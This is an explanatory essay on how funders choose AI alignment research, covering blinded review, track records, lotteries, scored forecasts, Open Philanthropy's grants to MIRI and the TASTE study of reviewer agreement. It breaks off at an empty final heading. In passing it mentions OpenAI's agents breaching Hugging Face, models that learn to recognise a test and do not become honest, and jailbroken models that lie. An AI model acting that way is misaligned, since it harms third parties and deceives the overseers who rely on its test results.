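# Blinded Review, Track Records, Lotteries and Scored Forecasts in Funding AI Alignment Research

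## What a funder of alignment research has to judge

A research grant is money that a government agency, a foundation or a private donor gives to a scientist or an organisation for a stated piece of work, without asking for repayment or a share in the results. The scientist who leads the work and is responsible for it is called the principal investigator. Applicants nearly always ask for more in total than the funder has, so someone must choose which applications to fund. Large public agencies, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for medicine and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for most other sciences, use peer review. Officials send each application to outside scientists who work on similar problems. These reviewers score it, usually meet to compare their scores, and advise the agency, which makes the award.

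Peer review gives the agency specialist knowledge that its officials lack, and it makes it harder for one official to favour friends. But it requires peers who understand the proposal, neither compete nor collaborate with the applicant, and agree well enough about good work for their scores to be comparable. Private foundations often do without peer review and let their own staff decide, perhaps after a few calls to advisers. Most philanthropic money for AI safety is awarded this way. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, describes how these staff, known as grantmakers, solicit proposals, look for promising work themselves and help to start new projects. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity whose main donor is also the field's largest funder.

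### Why alignment results are hard to check

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the prevention of misuse. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a *Request for Proposals* for technical research. It starts from the risk that AI systems could be misaligned, and its research areas include attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, studies of sophisticated misbehaviour, and theoretical work under the heading "trust from first principles".

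Open Philanthropy said it issued the call to find safety techniques for AI agents near the human level, and to find techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Researchers can now test the first kind of technique on real agents, but nobody can run the equivalent test on a superintelligence. Real failures of agents have also occurred. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators.

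A central disagreement in alignment research is how far evidence from present systems applies to much stronger ones. At one extreme is the view that a method that has worked on each generation of models will probably work on the next, which makes alignment an ordinary experimental science. At the other is the view that success on a weaker system is almost no evidence about a stronger one, because the dangerous failures appear only once a system can deceive or overpower the people overseeing it. Most researchers are somewhere in between. A reviewer's view on this question may decide their verdict on a proposal before they have read its methods.

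Researchers cannot study the systems that matter most, so they measure proxies, observable things that they hope will track what they care about. Suppose a team trains a model until it stops giving deceptive answers on a test. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test, and its score would be the same either way.

Publication is also a patchy proxy. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 AI safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 dealt with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and only nine with control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Control is the speciality of Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A funder who counted conference papers would learn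 little about what that grant produced.

The benefits of alignment research are also delayed. A theorem about how goals form during training helps nobody until a developer uses it, and most grants end well before that. Even then, success would consist largely of accidents that did not happen, so a funder looking back would struggle to tell a grant that prevented an accident from one that made no difference.

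### A field before its first paradigm

Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm here is an achievement so convincing that a scientific community takes it as the model for further work. The community then shares problems, methods and standards of success. Before the first paradigm, rival schools each build the subject from its foundations. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters treated attraction and friction as the basic facts, some gave repulsion equal standing, and others started from conduction. Most of them came to accept Benjamin Franklin's theory, in large part because it could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

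When a field has a paradigm, a funder's reviewers can ask whether a proposal addresses a recognised problem by an accepted method. Without one, they also have to judge the applicant's conception of the problem, and they may belong to a rival school. Open Philanthropy faced this difficulty early, when its reviewers disagreed about the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theory group it funded.

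People who accept the label disagree about what researchers should do in response. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, applies it to alignment and concludes that researchers must spend much of their effort explaining their frames, tools and agendas, because they have no common frame and explaining their own is a step towards one. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. He reads Kuhn as saying that a school wins by solving problems its rivals also consider pressing, as Franklin did, and that explanation alone is not enough. Kwa would therefore have researchers find out which problems matter to people in quite different camps (he names Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau) and work on those problems using whatever approach they favour.

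Alex Turner, who has himself published alignment theory, wrote with what he called medium-high confidence that terms like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" shield much alignment theorising from falsification. He also found it suspicious that many of the field's canonical ideas make no testable predictions until AI takeoff, the rapid rise of AI to dominance, has begun.

Turner's complaint is fair against a proposal that could never turn out wrong. It is weaker against the label, which may describe the field correctly even if some people use it as an excuse. The label also fits some areas better than others. Interpretability researchers can check many of their claims on real models, but theorists of superintelligent agents mostly cannot. A funder could reasonably accept that standards are unsettled and still ask each applicant what result would count against the approach, and whether anyone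 outside the applicant's school of thought would care if it succeeded.

Peer review also risks becoming circular. If senior researchers decide what good work is, and newcomers gain standing by producing what the seniors approve, the field can converge on a standard that nobody has tested. Reviewers would then agree more often even though their judgment had not improved.

### The size of the field and of its budget

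Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the latest count of the whole field, estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical areas such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese guessed the number at each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. The totals leave out the many researchers who work on safety only part-time. One commenter inferred from upward revisions to earlier years' figures that the new ones were probably 50 to 100% too low.

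Estimates of safety staffing at the large AI companies depend heavily on the definition used. McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 85 technical safety staff. Olson's rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reproduces, was about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Replacing McAleese's figure with hers would bring the total for the technical field to nearly 900. A range of 600 to 1,200 seems sensible for the field in 2025, and only some of those people are alignment researchers in the strict sense.

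Newcomers are entering the field quickly. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the field's entire technical workforce in 2025. Many conference papers on safety also come from outside the field's own institutions. Of 954 such papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a verifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

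Funding has grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Its public grants for AI safety came to roughly $400 million. The figures below are mid-2026 estimates for AI safety as a whole, and several are little better than informed guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
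|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Double the rise in its published total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Guess from $130m in grants so far and a $1bn plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Its own job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of its announced range, $20m to $40m |
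| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20m | Estimate for a new fund |

The columns add up to about $535 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high as measures of new money, because some funders give through others, so the same dollar can appear twice.

Few people decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. He was arguing for more recruits, but he had just left a grantmaking job at Coefficient and was well placed to know. If his estimate is right, each grantmaker would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million in 2026. The true load may be lighter, since Coefficient alone had about 70 staff on AI safety by mid-2026, though that figure probably includes support staff. 80,000 Hours warned that the shortage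 of grantmakers could delay much of the new spending by years.

Still larger sums may follow. Stan reported that Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of every kind. Berger's projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so. Dependence on AI companies also makes the budget fragile. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent thought the chance "not that low". Chen also suspected that the field's established donors were heavily exposed to AI.

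### Four ways to choose

Science funders who distrust their own judgment, or that of their reviewers, have tried several remedies. Four of them bear on alignment.

In blinded review, the reviewers do not know who wrote the proposal. If the applicants do not know the reviewers either, the review is dual-anonymous. Blinding is meant to remove the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person or institution raises the marks for everything else. It is harder in a small field, where a reviewer may recognise an author from the research agenda alone.

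Track-record weighting, unlike blinded review, takes into account what the applicant has already done. Finished work is easier to inspect than a plan. But the method favours people who have been funded before, is little help in judging someone who has just finished a fellowship, and carries over any faults in the proxies the field used to judge the earlier work. A funder cannot use it and blinding at the same stage of review, but can hide the names first and reveal them later.

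In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. The argument for this is that reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but cannot reliably rank the good ones. Where they can rank the good ones reliably, the lottery throws away useful information.

Scored forecasts leave the choice with the grantmaker and record how accurate the grantmaker's expectations were. Before the outcome is known, someone writes down the probability of a definite event, e.g. that a team will release a working tool within two years. The funder later compares the forecast with what happened, often using the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. The method needs events that a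 third party can verify by a fixed date, and in alignment the events easiest to verify may not be the ones that matter.

### Fairness, cost and quality

These remedies can improve different things. One is fairness to applicants, meaning that people with equally good proposals have the same chance, whatever their sex, race, employer or fame. Researchers can measure this soon after a decision by comparing the scores or success rates of different groups. Another is the time that selection takes, including the hours applicants spend writing and reviewers spend reading, and the months before a decision. This is also fairly easy to measure.

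The quality of the funded research is much harder to measure. It requires an accepted measure of good research, years of waiting, and some idea of what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Most trials of the four practices therefore measured fairness or the time and money spent, and a gain in either is not evidence of better science. Blinding might close a gap between two groups of applicants without changing the quality of the funded work, which would still be a gain in fairness. A lottery that saved thousands of hours of review without changing quality would also be worth having, especially for funders as short of staff as those in AI safety.

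Alignment funders would also struggle to measure quality for themselves, because they make so few grants. Coefficient's public list shows 226 AI safety grants in 2025. Suppose it had assigned half of them at random to a new selection method, and that 20% of grants normally succeed by some agreed standard. The new method would have to raise the success rate to roughly 37% for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

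## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and the dispute over outside review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that publicised the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to full-time technical research, most of it on a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in August 2016, the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). The case is a useful test of outside review because Open Philanthropy commissioned an unusual amount of it, published much of what the reviewers wrote, and made the grant even though most of them were unimpressed.

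### The commissioned reviews

MIRI's work often fell outside any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew few people who were clearly qualified to assess it. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. One was about self-reference, specifically how a program could check proofs about other programs that also check proofs, which Gödel's theorems make impossible in full generality. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to work out. For example, an extremely distant digit of pi either is or isn't 7, so ordinary probability theory gives the claim that it is 7 a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner without enough computing time to work out the digit would do better to say one in ten.

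Eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science, judged how sound, novel and difficult the papers were. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) judged whether such work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions. The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, had no outside reviewer. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

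Nine of the reviews appeared in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer of the self-reference paper admired it and estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project right away. The two published papers on logical uncertainty did much worse. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* did not find its results particularly interesting, and another wanted natural examples in which the new method beat older ones. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* found gaps in the main proof, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Of the four published reviews by advisers, one rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other three rated it at or near "less promising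 than usual".

Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed strongly that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

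The reviews show which parts of such work outsiders can judge. An expert in online learning could see the gaps in the proof regardless of their view of MIRI's goals. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

Soares and the reviewers disagreed about what the results were for. Two reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm was far too slow to use; one said its running time was doubly exponential, meaning it grows faster than any ordinary exponential. Soares considered an algorithm of any speed progress, because he was comparing it with ideal methods that no computer could run. He agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. He wrote that they were interesting because of the discovery that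 the simple ways of meeting two reasonable requirements, respecting logical relations and learning from observed patterns, did not fit together. A reviewer who read only one of the papers was unlikely to see that.

Soares traced his dispute with the advisers to two further questions that checking proofs could not have answered. The first was how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

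### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Because of the reviews, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave a smaller sum, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and few other funders were likely to support the work if it proved valuable. Open Philanthropy's staff also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and helping other researchers to start. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff thought there was a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude.

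Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. In October 2017, only 14 months after the first award, it committed $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. It had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, a result that no outsider had assessed the year before. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by the field in general and by at least one close adviser. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was this enthusiastic.

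Open Philanthropy added that it would not normally make such a grant on one review alone, and that its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical. It claimed only that the review made it more credible that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

How much weight one enthusiastic reviewer deserves depends on how many reviewers the funder asked. If each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being very enthusiastic about mediocre work, a funder who asks ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people of this standing it had asked about logical induction. But the result was new, and for a grant meant to have a small chance of a large success, a strong opinion from one excellent judge may be more informative than a lukewarm average.

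### The argument on the EA Forum

A few months later a philosopher of science named Dunja criticized the second grant on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* she set aside whether AI risk mattered and asked how the funder had judged this project. The grant was more than twice the size of a typical European Research Council starting grant, which is about €1.5 million, and the published explanation was very short. When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy answered that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

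Dunja argued that one reviewer's favourable opinion does not amount to an assessment. She said that a panel of experts should judge whether the methods suit the aims, that applicants should show expertise, for instance through publications, and that a funder with a topic in mind should invite competing proposals. In the discussion that followed, she suggested either an initial grant of about €1.5 million for a team of five over five years, with renewal tied to milestones, or dividing the money between two groups.

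Her complaint about the single reviewer needs qualifying, because Open Philanthropy had consulted a panel in 2016, and most of its members were unimpressed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave one new opinion enough weight to raise the annual payment to two and a half times its previous level, while the earlier doubts remained. That is arguably harder to defend than having no panel, though the panel's outside members had not seen the result that impressed the new reviewer. Commenters also corrected her account of MIRI's publications. Part of the logical induction paper had appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference in 2017, and one rough comparison put MIRI's output per person close to that of Norwegian computer scientists, at half a paper to one paper a year.

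The grant's main defender in the thread welcomed the idea that Open Philanthropy should specify the field's questions and say what a successful project would achieve in five years, but he doubted that anyone could do it yet. He said alignment was pre-paradigmatic and lacked even a formal statement of its problems. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had needed three years of writing to convey his basic intuitions, and had reached only a small group of people. He also argued that an open call might have backfired, because existing teams would have relabelled their current work to fit it. He preferred to give one grantmaker wide discretion, because a panel could seldom share the detailed understanding such decisions require.

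Dunja replied that a field can have experts even when its members disagree. Scientists from rival schools still share values such as consistency and explanatory power, even if they interpret them differently, and she thought Kuhn would have rejected the idea that anything goes. People who propose a new approach can at least state and defend the standards by which they want it judged. Without those standards, a funder cannot tell an original programme from a worthless one that is also described as pre-paradigmatic.

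Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. In her account, Wegener was too confident that his theory was true, and many geologists dismissed it too quickly. The theory had serious problems but offered clear lines of further work. An expert could therefore have judged it worth pursuing without accepting it, and a funder needs only that weaker judgment.

She also appealed to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a negative heuristic, which is a rule protecting certain core assumptions from refutation. It also has a positive heuristic, a plan for developing the theory that includes which problems to take up next. Dunja argued that if alignment researchers could not even specify their technical problems, their programme had neither heuristic, and she wondered why anyone should think it worth pursuing.

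This last argument overstates the case against MIRI's mathematics. Soares's account of the two papers describes something very like a positive heuristic: researchers wrote down two requirements, found that the simple methods for meeting them clashed, and looked for a method that met both, which led to logical induction. Other logicians could check each step, but not the link between that sequence of problems and the safety of a real AI system, on which the whole case for funding depended.

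Wegener's case was easier in that respect. His opponents also had to explain the matching fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic, whereas MIRI's critics could accept every theorem and still not see that it solved any problem of theirs. Her minimum demand still applies despite this difference. MIRI could have stated what result within a few years would show that its mathematics was relevant to practical AI, and Open Philanthropy could have published that statement with the grant.

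The defender's objection to an open call has also weakened with time. A call that suggests projects for each research area may have been premature in 2017, when far fewer people worked on the subject, but Open Philanthropy issued one for technical research in 2025, set out in *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

### What became of the research

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, bringing its three grants to $6.9 million. Its view of the main arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. By then MIRI kept much of its new research private by default, so outsiders had even less to assess. In 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team and made policy and public communication its priorities, after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The most capable AI systems have come from deep learning, the case in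 which the 2016 advisers expected MIRI's research programme to be least useful.

All this favours the sceptical reviewers' view of the research, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the grant was a good bet. A project with a 5% chance of producing something worth 40 times its cost returns, on average, twice what the funder spends, yet it fails 19 times out of 20. A worthless project fails every time, so a single failure hardly helps a funder tell the two apart. Open Philanthropy also had aims besides theorems, such as bringing more researchers into the field, and no one knows how many would have come anyway.

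A funder could use the same reasoning to excuse any failed grant, however careless. Testing it would require the funder to make many such grants, state each one's chance of success in advance in terms more precise than "nontrivial", and count how many succeeded.

### What the four practices would have changed

Open Philanthropy could have at least partly blinded its outside reviewers. They knew whose papers they were reading, and this affected what they wrote. One remarked that the MIRI researchers were "smart guys" with no real computer-science sensibilities, but that their steering committee was terrific. The self-reference paper hardly mentioned AI, so an editor could have removed the names and sent it to a logician. The advisers, however, would have recognised MIRI's agenda at once. Christiano had worked with MIRI, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff.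 More importantly, the case for both grants rested heavily on MIRI's history and outlook, so MIRI would probably have received nothing in 2016 on the strength of anonymous papers alone.

Open Philanthropy was already weighing MIRI's track record, since the reviewers were assessing finished work and the staff gave MIRI credit for its early influence. To apply track-record weighting more strictly, Open Philanthropy would have had to decide which record counted. MIRI looked weak if judged by publications in leading machine-learning venues, but it had a strong record of drawing attention to a problem that others had neglected.

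A lottery would have been of little use in choosing whom to fund, because Open Philanthropy was examining one organisation, not a pool of comparable proposals. The result would also have depended on the screening rule, since MIRI would probably have failed a screen based on average scores but passed one that admitted any proposal with a single well-qualified champion. A lottery could have helped set the size of the grant, though. A one-in-three chance of $1.5 million would have cost the same on average as the $500,000 that MIRI received, and a win would have paid for a full year of the expansion it wanted.

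Of the four methods, scored forecasts would have made the most difference, and MIRI supplied some. Before the reviews began, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his probabilities that outside reviewers would call each paper good, middling or bad. For "good" he gave 10% to the self-reference paper, 20% to *Inductive Coherence* and 8% to *Asymptotic Convergence*. If only the self-reference paper earned a good review, his Brier score over the five published outside reviews is 0.18, against 0.25 for someone who said 50% each time. About nine-tenths of his error came from that paper, which did far better than he expected. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported gaps in a central proof.

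Five reviews are too few to show whether Soares was a good forecaster, and he was forecasting reviewers' opinions, which are much easier to check than the value of the research. Open Philanthropy's staff have made scored forecasts about many of their other grants. In 2017 they could have asked for the probability that researchers outside MIRI would use logical induction in work on real AI systems by 2020. The answer would have given them something definite to check when they considered the next renewal.

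## How far alignment researchers agree about proposals

Reviewers' disagreement over MIRI's theoretical papers is not very surprising, because the papers were unusual. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether alignment researchers agree about more ordinary proposals. They were building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research, and the test needed an answer key. The closest thing available was the opinion of experienced researchers, so the team had to find out how consistent it was.

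### How the study worked

The team, two of them at Anthropic and one on its fellowship programme, began with 93 proposals for four-month projects, which researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have led to it. The team discarded the weak questions, added some of their own and kept 45. One came from an imagined developer whose defences did well on tests but failed against new attacks in real use. The model then wrote 80 proposals in answer to each question, and a mostly automated selection cut each set of 80 to three.

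Each of the 135 finished proposals was under 300 words and set out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and a method. The source proposals came from three experimental areas: control, scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). None proposed theoretical work of the kind MIRI did.

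Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and assigned four of them to each question. Working alone, each researcher scored the three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it.

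The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, whom the first had not talked to. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

| First researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
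| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two experienced researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not help overall. Only the judgments researchers held with strong confidence after talking did clearly better than chance, and those made up about a fifth of the comparisons.

The 68% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from about 60 comparisons, roughly half of them supplied by one researcher. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from 56% to 80%, and the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be luck. But any gain probably came from the exchange of reasons, since averaging the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' produced 57% agreement.

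For the final test, the team kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. The two proposals could come from different questions, and no proposal could appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each from the researchers in the opposite discussion pair and compared the two. Agreement estimated this way was 77%. A stricter count, limited to the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

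These higher figures describe cases where someone had already seen a large difference and felt sure of it. Such cases are uncommon, and 72% of all the scores were 2 or 3. Two researchers also supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs. When the team removed every pair containing one of the four most repeated proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%.

The proposals had no human author a reviewer could recognise, and no university or company whose reputation could raise the marks, so the study gives an idea of what blinded review could achieve in this field. Removing names would remove the halo effect, but two reviewers who each spent a few minutes on a short proposal would still agree only slightly more often than chance. Real applications would probably produce more agreement because they vary more than these proposals, which all came from one model and had already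 been through a selection that removed the worst.

Baig and colleagues had tried a less controlled version in December 2025. At the selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship, they slipped two model-written proposals in among those by working researchers. One came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either.

### What agreement implies about each judge

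A little arithmetic shows how good a single judge has to be to produce these figures. Suppose each pair of proposals has a latent consensus, meaning the preference that most of a very large group of qualified researchers would express. Suppose also that each judge matches it with probability q. Two judges agree when both match the consensus or both miss it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 0.62. Agreement of 68% implies 0.80, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

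If three judges vote, the majority matches the consensus with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is 0.68 for judges at 0.62 and 0.90 for judges at 0.80. Adding weak judges improves a panel slowly, and it would take eleven judges at 0.62 to do as well as one at 0.80.

All this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If two reviewers trained under the same mentor and share a blind spot, they will miss the consensus on the same proposals. They will then agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and adding a third reviewer from the same group will help less than the formula implies.

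The calculation also assumes that both judges have the same q. This fits the 68% only roughly, because the team selected only the first judge for strong confidence. If the second judge matched the consensus 62% of the time, as before, even a first judge who always matched it would agree with the second only 62% of the time. So unless the 68% was luck, the second judge also did better than usual on these comparisons, which suggests that strong confidence was partly a sign that a comparison was easy. A funder could not expect 0.90 from three reviewers across a whole pool of applications. It could let confident reviewers settle the easy cases quickly, and keep extra reviewers, or a lottery, for the others.

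### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the two researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6%, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question for 5%, and other reasons for the remaining 19%.

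About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or ignorance of earlier work. A funder can easily reduce these by giving reviewers more time or letting applicants answer questions. The two largest causes are harder to remove. The field's central dispute is about what to expect from future systems, and careful reading will not settle it.

One discussion concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first researcher's top choice was a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model's behaviour, because it was the simplest first step. The second thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. After talking, the first gave both proposals a 3 but still slightly preferred the simple check, and the second still preferred the other proposal. Both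 understood the proposals but wanted different things from a research project. A funder that had told its reviewers how much novelty mattered might have got the same ranking from both.

### Two committees at a machine-learning conference

Reviewers in older fields disagree too, including those who score NIH applications. The closest comparison for alignment is the NeurIPS conference, whose organisers have twice sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the 2014 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half the list of accepted papers would have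 changed if the organisers had run the process again.

The gap between 74% and 53% agreement overstates the difference in reliability, because most NeurIPS submissions are rejected and two committees will often agree on a rejection by chance. Each committee in 2014 accepted a little under a quarter of its papers. If both had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Their actual disagreement was about a quarter lower than that. By the same measure, disagreement among the TASTE researchers was 6% lower than chance before discussion, 36% lower in their confident judgments after it, and 54% lower on the 92 selected pairs.

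The conference did better than the unfiltered alignment judgments, but its committees read finished papers with results, and each decision combined several reviewers' views. The more favourable TASTE figures leave out the doubtful cases, which a conference or funder also has to decide. So alignment researchers may be no worse at judging than other machine-learning researchers, even though single judgments of short plans are much noisier than a committee's decision on a finished paper.

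### AI models as judges

Funders short of staff might want to use a model for some of the reviewing. Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs and the researchers' instructions, and asked which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right most often, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was last at 41%.

These scores look much like guessing. The models averaged 52%, and if 19 people flipped coins over 92 pairs, the best would on average score about 60% and the worst about 40%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and it improved similarly with more effort when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 51% and 48%, although both were among the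 leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Several models changed their verdict when the team swapped the order of the proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions to ignore this. For five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

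The human benchmark of 77% also somewhat overstates how well people do, because it comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt confident, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, ordinary researchers scored 53% on a broader and harder set of comparisons. The scores do not show that a model is a worse reviewer than one hurried person, but they give a funder no reason to rank applications by a model's preference.

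Models do far better when experiments can prove their judgments wrong. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Sherburn measured how much computing a researcher, human or model, needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Skill at choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem evidently does not guarantee skill at predicting which problems safety researchers will think worth funding.

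A model that reviews funding applications may also favour those written with AI help. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave scores close to those of human reviewers but ranked the proposals differently. It scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, while the human panel saw almost no difference. The two kinds of team tackled the same research question in only one case out of 20, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap in the model's scores.

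Checking for earlier work looks like a safer job for a model, since not knowing about it caused 9% of the human disagreements. The research institute Ai2 tested models as judges of novelty and reported in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes in the procedure could produce very different verdicts. Asking a model for a list of similar papers, which a reviewer can read, would be more useful than asking it whether an idea is new.

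### Agreement and correctness

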